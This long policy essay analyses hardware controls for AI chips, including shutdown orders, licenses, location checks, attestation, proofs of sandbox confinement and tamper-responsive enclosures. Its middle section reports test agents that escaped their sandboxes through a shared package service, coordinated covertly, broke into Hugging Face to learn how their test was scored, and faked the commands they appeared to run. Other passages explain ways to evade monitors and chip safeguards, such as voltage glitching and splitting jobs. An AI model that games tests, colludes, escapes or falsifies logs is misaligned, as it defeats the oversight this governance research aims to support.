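Deciding whether to order a complete shutdown may require a great deal of information, even though carrying it out requires little. A license, a location or a FLOP count cannot show whether a system has hidden an action from its monitors. The bill relies partly on companies to report incidents, and gives them 15 days to do so after they learn of one, which is a long time in an emergency.

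The bill would also require more selective controls than a power cut. Companies would need to be able to suspend individual users, and the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Two racks of chips may draw the same power while one schedules hospital appointments and the other runs the system that caused the incident. Companies probably know which rack is which, so it makes sense to give them the switch.

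The bill also depends on the company's cooperation. Ignoring an order to shut down a system could cost up to $20 million a day, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by complying. The government could also go to court. Neither remedy would work against someone running a stolen copy of the weights on other chips.

### Exemptions for harmless work

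Crude controls stop a lot of harmless work. A cap on total computation could shut down a chatbot or a climate simulation to prevent a secret training run. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions would delay some of AI's benefits.

A regulator could keep the crude rule as the default and grant exemptions to owners who provide evidence of what their chips computed. For example, during a pause on training, the regulator might limit every large cluster to 1 percent of its usual allowance. A company with 10,000 chips could use 8,000 of them to run one registered chatbot model and supply attested logs showing that those chips did nothing else. The regulator would then restore the full allowance for those 8,000 chips and keep the limit on the other 2,000.

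Checking an application for exemption is easier than searching for forbidden workloads. A classifier that looks for secret training has to detect it however it is disguised, whereas an exemption check only has to confirm that the chips are running the workload described in the application. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the chips stay under the general limit. Owners who would rather keep their work secret don't have to apply. An owner could still get an exemption by submitting false logs, so the evidence has to be hard to forge.

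Kulp and colleagues (RAND, 2024), who proposed the slowdown for unlicensed chips, looked for hardware features that could justify exempting products from export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. CNAS (2024) likewise recommended that the Commerce Department exempt chips with an agreed set of security features from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes keeping existing controls and expanding them only for less secure chips.

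Those proposals exempt a chip for its built-in features, before anyone knows what it will run. Aarne and Petrie also consider exemptions for particular workloads. For example, chips could block large training runs unless the user had specific authorization, or could run only approved models with protections against misuse. They also consider letting small clusters with little network bandwidth run anything, since malicious users could probably obtain that much computing power anyway.

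One proposal is to make some approvals irrevocable, so that a government could never use the controls to turn off a model that authorities had once confirmed to be safe. This assumes the authorities were right. If users later found a way to get dangerous help from an approved model, the chips would have to keep running it.

Barnett and colleagues leave open whether a halt should shut chips off completely or permit some verified workloads. They expect the answer to depend partly on progress in verification. If verification isn't ready when a crisis comes, governments may only be able to shut chips off completely.

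### The cost of a wrong decision

How strict the general limit should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a workload is dangerous, S the cost of stopping it if it is harmless, and D the damage from letting it continue if it is dangerous. Stopping it has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × S,

which is the same as p > S / (S + D).

Leaving the company's 10,000 chips idle for a week would cost about $3.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A mistaken order under the AI Kill Switch Act could easily last that long, because the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary has five days to answer, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the danger is $100 million in damage, the bill's threshold, a week's shutdown is worthwhile whenever the probability of that damage is above about 3 percent.

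The result changes if the regulator knows that one cluster is dangerous but not which one. Stopping 10 million chips for a week would cost about $3.4 billion, far more than the $100 million in damage it would prevent. A registry or location check that identified the right cluster would avoid nearly all of that cost without revealing anything about the other workloads.

These figures leave out harm to people who depend on the chips, and the damage from a dangerous system could be far greater than $100 million. If it were $10 billion, stopping the company's cluster for a week would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.03 percent. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so a regulator worried about extreme damage would stop almost anything that looked suspicious. Content-level evidence is then valuable to honest owners because they can use it to lower the regulator's estimate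 of the probability.

Wrongly pausing a training run is also easier to undo than wrongly letting it finish. The company can resume the run if it has kept the weights, as the bill requires, but people may copy a finished model. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once its weights reach malicious actors or the public. Stopping a chatbot can immediately harm people who rely on it, while delaying a new model mostly means lost time and money. A regulator could therefore reasonably pause a suspicious training run on weaker evidence than it would need to shut down a service already in use.

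## Governance goals that depend on what the workload does

A company could hold valid licenses for all 10,000 of its chips, keep them in Malaysia and stay within its computing limit while it serves a chatbot with the safety filter switched off. Licenses, location checks and meters give the same readings whether the filter is on or off, so they are not enough to enforce a rule that requires it. For the same reason, they are not enough to enforce rules about safety tests, training data, fine-tuning and the conduct of AI agents. A regulator needs content-level evidence for all of these rules, though some require more than others.

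### Serving a model only with its required safeguards

Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot on condition that a second model, the filter, checks every reply and withholds dangerous ones. One cluster runs both models. Another drops the filter and uses the computing power it saves to answer more customers. Only the first cluster complies, but if both do the same total computation, no usage meter can distinguish them.

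Safeguards around a model can greatly change its behavior. OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a command line, that turn their output into actions. With the instructions and software of a public product, the agents attacked computers outside their assigned task less than 1 percent as often as they did with the lighter setup used for research.

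Verifying the identity of the approved system is enough for this rule, as long as the authority approves the whole serving program. Fingerprints of the chatbot and the filter show only that both are loaded, and the company could still ignore the filter's verdicts. The authority therefore also has to review the code that connects them, and attestation can then show that the servers run exactly that code. A formal proof would help mainly if the company changed its serving software every week, because the company could prove that each new version sends only replies the filter has passed, instead of waiting for another review.

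*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enforce such a rule, called controlled deployment. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only chosen flexHEG devices can decrypt them, and those devices run the model only with its safeguards. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run it. A leading AI country could also use this method to give a rival permanent, private use of a model without letting the rival copy or alter it.

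Other safeguards are harder to check. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring every developer to use a minimum amount of computing power to supervise each deployed model, with the method left to the developer. A regulator could verify the amount from a declared compute graph. The rule would reduce the temptation to save money on supervision, but it would not guarantee that the supervision works, because a company could comply by running a supervisor that approves everything.

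### Running safety evaluations before release

Two companies each plan to release a new model. The first has a server answer 10,000 test questions about weapons. The second has an identical server answer 10,000 ordinary staff questions of the same length. Only the first has met a rule that requires safety tests before release.

A signed log can show the difference by recording the score and fingerprints of the weights, the test and the scoring program. The regulator would compare the weights' fingerprint with that of the released model, to catch a company that tested a harmless version and released another.

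The log does not have to reveal the model or the test. According to Petrie and colleagues, a flexHEG device could hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, and show both parties only the result. They report that a prototype already does this with confidential computing. Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass.

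An evaluator who doesn't trust the chips could ask for a cryptographic proof instead. If each of the 10,000 questions took 2,000 tokens, including its answer, the test would involve 20 million tokens. At the speed Solberg measured for Sable on a 32-billion-parameter model, one GPU could prove them all in just over five days, which would be affordable for a single evaluation.

The rule could also apply during training. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that chips could pause a training run until the model passes the required evaluations.

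None of this evidence shows whether the score reflects what the model can do. A developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, and making tests robust to this is "a very difficult open problem", according to Petrie and colleagues. The training records might show that no such training took place, but checking them without exposing the developer's secrets would also be difficult.

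A company could also train several networks that each pass the test and combine them into a more capable system. A chip running one network can't easily detect the others. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an authenticated connection between each human user and the network, so that the company can't pass off one network's output as a user's message. That requirement would be awkward for the many products in which software sends the questions.

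### Excluding banned training data or methods

Suppose two companies each train a model on 10 trillion tokens of text. One of them replaces a billion of those tokens with banned research on dangerous viruses. The models are the same size and process the same amount of text, so usage meters record the same amount of computation for both.

The log for this rule would contain a fingerprint of every training file. Comparing those fingerprints with a list of banned files would be nearly useless, because changing one character in a file changes its fingerprint. A list of approved files works better, since an altered file no longer matches. Petrie and colleagues mention requiring all the data to come from audited datasets, but call this approach naive. It would be hard to apply when a model generates some of its own training data.

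Reading a random sample of the data is a poor way to find a small amount of banned text. The viruses account for one token in 10,000. An auditor who read 1,000 passages chosen at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding any of the banned research, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Sampled recomputation can instead check that the training used the files in the log. The fingerprints can then cover every file. Aarne and Petrie think a simple detector on the guarantee processor might be able to recognize and block some risky biological data.

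Rules about training methods are less developed. Signed records might show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. But Petrie and colleagues point out that knowing this alone may not be very useful, and they hope researchers will learn which methods affect safety.

Instead of logging the files its training program reads, a company could prove in advance the formal property that the program reads only approved files. The proof would prevent a violation that a log would only reveal. But a log is usually enough, because the authority can demand it before the weights leave the cluster. If it shows banned data, the company can delete the model before anyone uses it.

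The regulator also has to rule out a second, secret training run. It would compare the total computation in all the signed records with the amount the data center could have performed, a method Petrie and colleagues call "compute accounting". If the records account for 99 percent of the 10^25 FLOP that the company's chips can perform in about a month, the missing 1 percent is 10^23 FLOP, which is far too little to train a leading model from scratch but plenty to fine-tune an existing one.

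### Preventing harmful fine-tuning that uses little computation

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of customer-service conversations. Another uses the same amount of text to train the model to answer dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so each customer needs about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

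A server with eight of the company's chips could do either job in about 22 minutes. A computing limit low enough to prevent the second job would stop almost all other work. Petrie and colleagues consider restricting such small amounts of computation "largely futile", because malicious users can nearly always find enough unrestricted chips.

A regulator is more likely to succeed by controlling the weights. Anyone can fine-tune published weights on chips that produce no evidence. But if the developer encrypts the weights so that only approved devices can decrypt them, those devices can control what customers do with them. Aarne and Petrie describe this as "a kind of logical wall" around a group of trusted chips.

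Inside the wall, a log could record the training data and the fingerprints of the weights before and after each job. But a customer might copy the altered model to other chips before anyone read the log. Many customers would also bring their own code, so the authority couldn't rely on a list of reviewed programs. A proof is more useful here than for training data, because it could show in advance that an unfamiliar program never changes the weights or never sends an altered copy outside the wall.

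The proof could not distinguish harmful fine-tuning from the customer-service job, because both change the weights. It could support a ban on all fine-tuning of a particular model, or a rule that keeps every altered copy inside the wall until somebody has tested it. The testing rule would let the customer-service model out after its evaluation.

Petrie and colleagues also consider models that developers allow outside the wall. They think fine-tuning or combining such models is unlikely to add more capability than about ten times as much computation would, so a regulator could account for this by setting a lower threshold for release. That margin may be reasonable for capability, but it doesn't address fine-tuning that removes refusals, because the model already has the dangerous knowledge.

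### Confining AI agents to permitted systems

Suppose a security company asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own server. Later, the same agent, running on the same chips, breaks into someone else's server and generates about as much text. Even verifying which model ran can't distinguish the two jobs, because both use the same approved weights. The AI chips produce only text, and another computer carries out the commands.

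A log of those commands and the resulting network connections would show which server the agent attacked, but it might be too late if the agent had already stolen data or damaged the server.

A proof could prevent the second job without predicting what the neural network will write. Let A be the set of computers the agent may contact. The property is

for every sequence of commands w, every computer contacted as a result of w is in A.

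The proof covers every sequence of commands, including any that the most capable agent could write, so the supplier doesn't need to know anything about the agent. The proof applies to the sandbox, which is the isolated computer that carries out the commands, and to the network around it. Both consist of conventional hardware and software, and the rule has an exact definition, unlike a rule against replies that help build a weapon.

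### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes with restricted internet access, and that the company reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents found ways to leave one another messages on that service and to send internet requests through it. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

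METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on a test, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how it was scored.

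Licenses and location checks would have given no warning, because OpenAI was entitled to use its chips and the chips did not move while the agents broke into computers elsewhere.

On a usage meter, the agents' activity would have looked like a demanding evaluation. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the message board, but long reasoning is also normal for honest work on a hard problem. FlexHEG's logs of shared computation would probably not have revealed the cooperation either, because the agents exchanged short messages through a service that needs no AI chips. If the 70,000 messages and files averaged 1 kilobyte, they would total 70 megabytes, which a busy chatbot could receive from its users within minutes.

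Attestation could have confirmed that the chips were running the expected models without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI had chosen that setup for a test. A rule requiring safeguards would need an exception for such tests, so it would have allowed the setup in which the attack took place.

Monitoring produced useful evidence. According to OpenAI, staff traced a security alert to the agents on June 27 and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. A regulator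 with the same logs would also have needed people who understood the alerts and had the authority to stop the test.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of attack would be a fairer test.

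The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings may be right, because METR describes agents running a different command from the one they appeared to run. An intact log could therefore show the apparent command instead of the one that ran. A regulator would be safer using equipment the agent can't control to record actual network connections.

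### Extending a proof to the sandbox and network

A proof about the program running on OpenAI's AI chips would not have prevented the attack, because that program could have stayed within its assigned memory and left the model's weights unchanged.

A narrow proof about the sandbox could also have failed to contain the agents. OpenAI notes that they had no direct internet access during the test, so a proof of exactly that might have been valid, but they got out through the package service. The property defined above also covers indirect contact, so proving it would have required showing that the package service could never forward any other request. It could, so a system that required this proof would have refused to start the test, unless somebody had assumed that the service was safe.

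OpenAI could make the proof easier by copying the necessary packages to read-only storage and disconnecting that storage from the internet. The proof would no longer have to cover a large, complicated service made by another company. Tests that need live websites would still require a connection and a proof about whatever controls that connection.

Preventing the agents from cooperating also requires that nothing one agent does can change what another observes. METR points out that the package service did not keep its users' activity separate. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would remove that channel, but agents on the same processor might still signal to one another by slowing it down.

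Even a proof about Hugging Face's own computers could have stopped OpenAI's agents only if its specification ruled out what they did. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed in a public dataset. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest the specification that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, and logging in with the exposed credentials satisfies it. The agents then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain more access, which a broader proof might have blocked.

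An AI chip could help with enforcement even though the sandbox runs elsewhere. The guarantee processor could encrypt the agent's output so that only a sandbox with a valid proof could decrypt it, much as controlled deployment encrypts weights for approved devices. The authority would then have to trust the sandbox's hardware as well as the AI chip.

### When a proof adds the most

A formal proof is most valuable when the authority has not seen the program before, the important property has a formal definition, and detecting a violation afterward would be too late.

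If the authority has already reviewed the program, attestation can show that a chip is running it. A supplier can't prove that a workload has a property nobody can define. If the harm can be undone, as when a company can delete a model trained on banned data, a log is enough and takes less effort than a proof.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI could cause harm so great that punishment afterwards would be meaningless. They also explain why periodic inspections may not be enough. Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits based on how quickly a country could produce material for a weapon, but it is harder to predict how quickly an AI project will gain a dangerous ability.

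Detection prevents harm only if people can respond in time. After the July attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and pausing the activity if staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The agents took about three days to get from the internet to their first break-in at Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would have been acceptable. Stealing a model can be much faster, since a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 140 gigabytes of weights in under two minutes.

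The five goals meet the three conditions to different degrees.

| Goal | Is the program new? | Can anyone state the property formally? | Is later detection too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Only if the serving software changes often | Yes, for sending every reply through the filter | Yes, if one reply could cause serious harm |
| Safety evaluations | Rarely | Only for running the test correctly | No, if the authority reads the log before release |
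| Training data and methods | Often | Yes, for using only approved files | No, if the weights are still in the cluster |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Often | Only for broader bans, such as on any change to the weights | Yes, once an altered copy gets out |
| Confining agents | Often, because sandboxes change | Yes, for the computers an agent may contact | Yes, if the attack is fast |

Confining agents is the goal that best fits proof-gated workloads. An ordinary firewall can also block forbidden connections, and an authority could review its code once, but each later change creates a system that the authority hasn't reviewed. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. If the supplier can produce a new proof after each change, a computer can check it far more quickly than a person could repeat the review.

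### Whether anything short of a proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only reliable defense against an AI far more capable than people, because even such a system can't do what is provably impossible. OpenAI's lesson from the July attack was instead to use several independent controls and assume that none is perfect.

Suppose three controls each miss one attack in 100, independently of one another. One attack in a million would get past all three, so if 1,200 agents each tried 1,000 different attacks, the chance that at least one attack would succeed would be about 70 percent (1 − e^−1.2). A valid proof doesn't get weaker as the number of attempts rises, and that is a strong reason to prefer one for a boundary that capable agents will keep testing. The danger is that the proof may rest on a false assumption. If it leaves out a way for the package service to reach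 the internet, an agent that finds that route may be able to use it every time.

The main objection to relying on proofs is that people can't specify the behavior they want. David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG was a chip that would enforce a full set of rules automatically and report nothing to any authority. The paper he co-wrote with Petrie and colleagues concludes that key parts of this idea are probably infeasible, at least in early versions, partly because many safety properties "cannot, at least initially, be defined precisely enough" for a chip to check. Research could still produce better definitions, and Aarne and Petrie mention automated lie detection for AI systems as one possible result.

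Tegmark and Omohundro want to guarantee that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons. A rule about permitted computers is a reasonable start on "never escapes". "Never lies" would require a formal account of what the AI believes, and "never invents biological weapons" is hard to define for the same reason as "gives no help in building a weapon".

Tegmark and Omohundro's partial answer is to demand proofs about individual actions. They apply this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make the DNA. Under their proposal, the laboratory's machine would make the DNA only if given a proof that it was safe. Judging one DNA sequence is a narrower task than predicting everything a model might write, but someone would still have to define formally which sequences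 are safe for humans. Nobody understands biology well enough to do that for every sequence.

To establish that only proof is enough, Tegmark and Omohundro would have to show that a useful AI system can meet a specification that rules out a serious harm, that the proof's assumptions hold in the real world, and that well-designed combinations of other controls fail where the proof succeeds. One informative experiment would be to put agents like those from July in a sandbox with a proof of confinement, give them the sandbox's full design, and reward them for escaping. An escape would reveal a false assumption. If none escaped, that would be encouraging, though a more capable agent might still succeed.

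Confinement is a useful guarantee that people can already specify, even if nobody can define "safe", so the skeptics would have to show that a confined agent can still cause serious harms. They have a good case for many kinds of agent. An agent allowed to email customers can defraud them without contacting a forbidden computer, and a programming agent can hide a flaw in code that its owner later installs. But skeptics who would rely on monitoring instead would have to show that it still works when the agent is more capable than its monitors, and that people will act on the alerts in time.

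## Combining the controls on one chip: shared weaknesses, authority, cost and timing

Applied to AI chips, OpenAI's preference for several imperfect controls suggests putting a license, a location check, a meter and a proof check on the same device. They fit together easily because whoever signs a license can attach conditions to it, such as the evidence of compliance that Petrie and Aarne would require before renewal. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, a design for governing deployed AI agents, put the conditions in the license itself:

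L = (model identity, budget, time window, policy).

The chip stops when it has used up the budget or the window closes, whichever comes first. The budget has to be in a unit the chip can count, such as FLOP, tokens or running time.

### One month under the combined scheme

Suppose each of the company's 10,000 chips in Malaysia receives a license for March. The license names the registered chatbot and allows 10^21 FLOP, enough for about 29 days of continuous work at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. Under the policy, the approved chatbot program may run without a proof. Any other program that could perform more than 10^18 FLOP, about 42 minutes of work for one chip, needs a proof that it writes only to its assigned memory and never changes the chatbot's weights.

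| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Each chip checks the license's signature and nonce, and the chatbot's fingerprint | The chips start work |
| March 9 | Engineers submit a data-processing program with a gap in its proof | The chips refuse to run it |
| March 11 | The engineers submit a complete proof | The chips run the program |
| March 24 | A server in Singapore sends every chip a location challenge | 9,940 chips answer within 10 milliseconds and 60 stay silent |
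| March 27 | An auditor compares the workload logs with the meter readings | The logs explain 99.5 percent of the computation |
| March 31 | The March licenses expire | 9,940 chips continue under new licenses and 60 stop |

On March 24, each chip should sign a single reply containing its meter reading, a fingerprint of its workload log and the nonce for its next license. If these were separate messages, the company could get a license for a chip in China by sending that chip's nonce with a location reply from a chip in Malaysia.

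The unexplained 0.5 percent of the computation could be as much as 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The authority might ask the company to account for it, or might grant the company a smaller budget for April.

The proof requirement needs a second limit, because the company could split a large job into pieces of just under 10^18 FLOP. A thousand such pieces would use up a chip's monthly budget without any proof. The policy could cap all unproven programs together at 1 percent of the budget. That would still leave 10^23 FLOP across the cluster, enough to fine-tune an existing model.

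Combining the checks closes some gaps that each check would leave open on its own. For example, a smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, and in the embedded off-switch design, a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. The chip therefore could not work in China without a new license, and the authority would not issue one without a new location reply.

Chandra and colleagues separate the slow decision to issue a license from the fast checks on the chip. The chip counts its work and checks proofs locally, so an outage at the Singapore server on March 10 would not interrupt the chatbot. But the authority learns about some violations late. If the company started a disguised training run on March 2, the auditor could not notice it until March 27, and the chips could continue until March 31.

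An expiry date would stop owners from saving up unused allowances, but it requires a clock that they can't set back. This clock is another component to protect and would probably need to be inside a tamper-protected enclosure.

### Four checks that fail together

The earlier calculation for three controls multiplied their failure rates, which is valid only if they fail independently. Let m be the chance that one control misses a violation, and q the chance that an attacker disables all four by breaking something they share. If the separate misses are independent, the violation succeeds with probability

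q + (1 − q) × m^4.

If m is 10 percent and q is 1 percent, the result is 1.01 percent. Adding a fifth control reduces it only to about 1.001 percent, while halving q instead reduces it to about 0.51 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that all four controls can detect the same violation, and a location check can't detect secret training.

Several parts could fail in this way.

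| Shared part | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| The chip's private key | Answer location checks from another computer and sign false logs and meter readings |
| The firmware that applies the rules | Ignore expired licenses, stop the meter and run programs without proofs |
| The clock | Extend a license and hide gaps in the logs |
| The keys for signing licenses and updates | Issue unlimited licenses or install firmware with no rules |
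| The enclosure | Reach the key, the firmware and the clock |

Proof checking doesn't protect a chip if an attacker can bypass the gate that requires a valid proof. In the earlier example, a chip rejected a routine that would have written to slot 1,000, outside its memory region. If an attacker makes the chip skip the instruction that acts on the rejection, the routine runs even though the checker correctly finds that the proof fails.

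Attackers already skip instructions like this. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker replaces a device's firmware and disturbs its power supply while secure boot checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the check can wrongly succeed. One defense is to repeat the check. If a glitch works once in 100 attempts, three independent checks reduce that to once in a million. At one restart a minute, the attacker would need nearly two years on average to unlock one chip.

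Ansari cites a history of flaws in Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some attacks on SGX deduce secrets from side effects such as timing, and others force the processor into errors. A regulator should therefore treat attestations as strong evidence but recognize that a newly discovered flaw can suddenly make them worthless. If a flaw exposes the keys that sign attestations, an ordinary computer can produce an attestation, indistinguishable from a real one, for a workload that never ran. The regulator needs a way to revoke those keys, and other grounds for trusting the affected chips' reports in the meantime.

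Hardware encryption has a similar weakness. Ansari notes that if researchers break an algorithm built into a chip's circuits, the owner may have to replace the chip. Licenses, location replies and firmware updates would probably all use the same signature algorithm.

One compromised chip can also undermine evidence from others. To save work, Petrie and Aarne's design gives each sender one encryption key, which it shares with every chip that receives its data. An attacker who opened one of the company's chips could read messages from all the chips that send to it, and might forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a summary of their earlier messages with their private keys, which the attacker would not have.

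An attacker may have to break only one chip to steal a model, but has to break thousands to escape the licensing system for a large training run. The same enclosure could therefore be good enough to enforce a cap on computation but too weak to protect a model's weights.

More independent evidence has to come from outside the chip. Inspectors can count the chips, and the power company can report how much electricity the site uses. In *Part III* of the flexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest tamper-resistant cameras from a party that both sides trust. The camera footage would remain even if someone forged a chip's log. They also suggest that chips record each loss of power, so that inspectors can ask about the gaps.

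They also propose checks during manufacturing, in case someone adds a backdoor before the chips reach their owners. If inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, picked at random, they would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of examining at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. They would still have to recognize the backdoor. Assigning devices to customers at random would make it harder for an attacker to buy the compromised batch.

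### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures

Tampering with a tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces that an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Some Cold War seals were apparently broken, but breaking thousands in one data center unnoticed would be much harder.

A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering automatically. In one design, a conducting mesh surrounds the electronics, and sensors measure its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the mesh changes the readings, and the device then erases its keys. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged.

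Erasing the keys protects secrets, but an owner who openly breaks the rules may want only the computing power. To stop that owner, the device would also have to destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: discharging a capacitor through the chip, permanently connecting tiny antifuses throughout its circuits, or igniting a layer of nanothermite on its surface. A manufacturer could add the capacitor to existing designs, but antifuses would require a new chip.

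Another option is for the device to derive the key by measuring small physical irregularities in the enclosure's mesh, so that breaking the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. To make the chip unusable without the key, the manufacturer would have to encrypt something the chip needs, such as its firmware, and a single employee could unlock every chip by leaking an unencrypted copy.

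In the combined scheme, tamper evidence may be enough for the logs and location replies. Licensing needs the tamper-responsive enclosure, because an expired license has to stop even an owner who no longer cares about broken seals.

Tamper-responsive enclosures are harder on honest owners. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per chip per year, the company would lose about ten working chips a year. Routine repairs are a bigger problem. Meta's 54-day training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 466 interruptions on 16,000 chips, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, the company would have about five interruptions a day. Technicians would often have a legitimate reason to open an enclosure, though not for every interruption.

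Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but the rack is more likely to need repair. If each chip had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, a rack of 72 would have a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.99^72) of at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working without being opened.

The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from one Nvidia B200. A layer between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure around both needs openings for air or pipes, which an attacker could try to use.

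Small security modules have had this kind of protection for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that a nation-state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

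The protection needed depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for software flaws, and well-funded criminal groups to also use voltage glitches and measurements of power use. States can edit circuits with ion beams, but editing thousands of chips would be uneconomical even for them, so he worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during manufacturing. He argues that tampering should be more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and should leave evidence if a state attempts it. This standard is sensible for verification, but evidence of tampering won't stop a state that has openly left an agreement.

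Stronger protection also takes up space on the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block in the embedded off-switch design once designers add defenses against glitches and power measurements. If those defenses tripled the size of a block, 10,000 blocks would use 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5 percent. That still seems acceptable, although larger blocks would be harder to place.

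### Who has the power and what they learn

The combined scheme gives several parties different powers over the same chip.

| Party | Power | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| License issuer | Can stop any chip by refusing to renew its license | The chip's identity and whether it passed the other checks |
| Owner of the location servers | Can make chips in a region fail the location check | When each chip replies and its maximum distance |
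| Auditor | Can withhold the approval needed for renewal | Anything from a yes-or-no result to the full code, data and weights |
| Author of the specification | Decides which programs the chips refuse | Nothing about any particular workload |
| Signers of firmware updates | Can change all the other rules | Which version each chip runs |

The proof gate discloses the least about the owner's work, because the chip can check the proof locally and report nothing. But whoever writes the specification may have the broadest power. A rule that no program may change a model's weights would stop fine-tuning on every chip that enforces it, including chips in hospitals and universities, and the person who wrote the rule would never have to look at a workload.

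The parties could learn much more by pooling their records. From the meter readings, locations and logs of all 10,000 chips, they might infer that the company was preparing a new model. To prevent this, the location server and the auditor could each send the issuer only a signed yes or no. Petrie and Aarne also suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a one-way link, so that nothing can leak out of the data center. That would work for licenses signed in advance, but the combined scheme would also need an outgoing channel because the chips must send out nonces and evidence.

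Tying evidence to a license also makes demands for evidence harder to refuse. Aarne and Petrie point out that in a system based only on verification, users know what they are disclosing and can reject an illegal demand. Under the combined scheme, a company that rejected one would lose the use of its chips when their licenses ran out, so it would need a way to appeal before then.

Chandra and colleagues similarly separate facts from judgments. Attestation can establish which model ran, how much computation it used and whether it stayed in its sandbox, but someone has to judge whether the model harmed anybody. They would let people challenge a finding of harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. They also want a halt to begin as a pause for review. That is a good default for a disputed audit, but too slow for an attack that finishes in minutes.

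In their design, whoever controls the license-signing key has the real authority, even if the law names someone else. A fixed hardware limit would prevent any license from granting more than a certified amount. But a thief with a stolen key could sign one license after another, so to contain the damage, the limit would have to apply to the total granted by all licenses over a period.

### Approval by k of n parties

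FlexHEG's rule is that at least k of n parties must sign a firmware update, and the same rule could divide authority over licenses. A thief would then need k keys to forge a license, while any n − k + 1 parties could block a license by refusing to sign. The table assumes five signers, each with an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of its key.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block | Chance per year that thieves can forge an approval |
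|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | About 1 in 10 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | About 1 in 13,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | About 1 in 310 million |

The best choice depends on what the signatures allow. For licenses, Aarne and Petrie consider accepting a signature from any one of several major states. A chip would stop only if all of them refused, which would protect owners from a single hostile government. But any of these states could keep licensing its own secret project, so the arrangement would not enforce a treaty between them.

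They describe a system in which every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each update would expire after, say, three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules indefinitely. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the current version, so one state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

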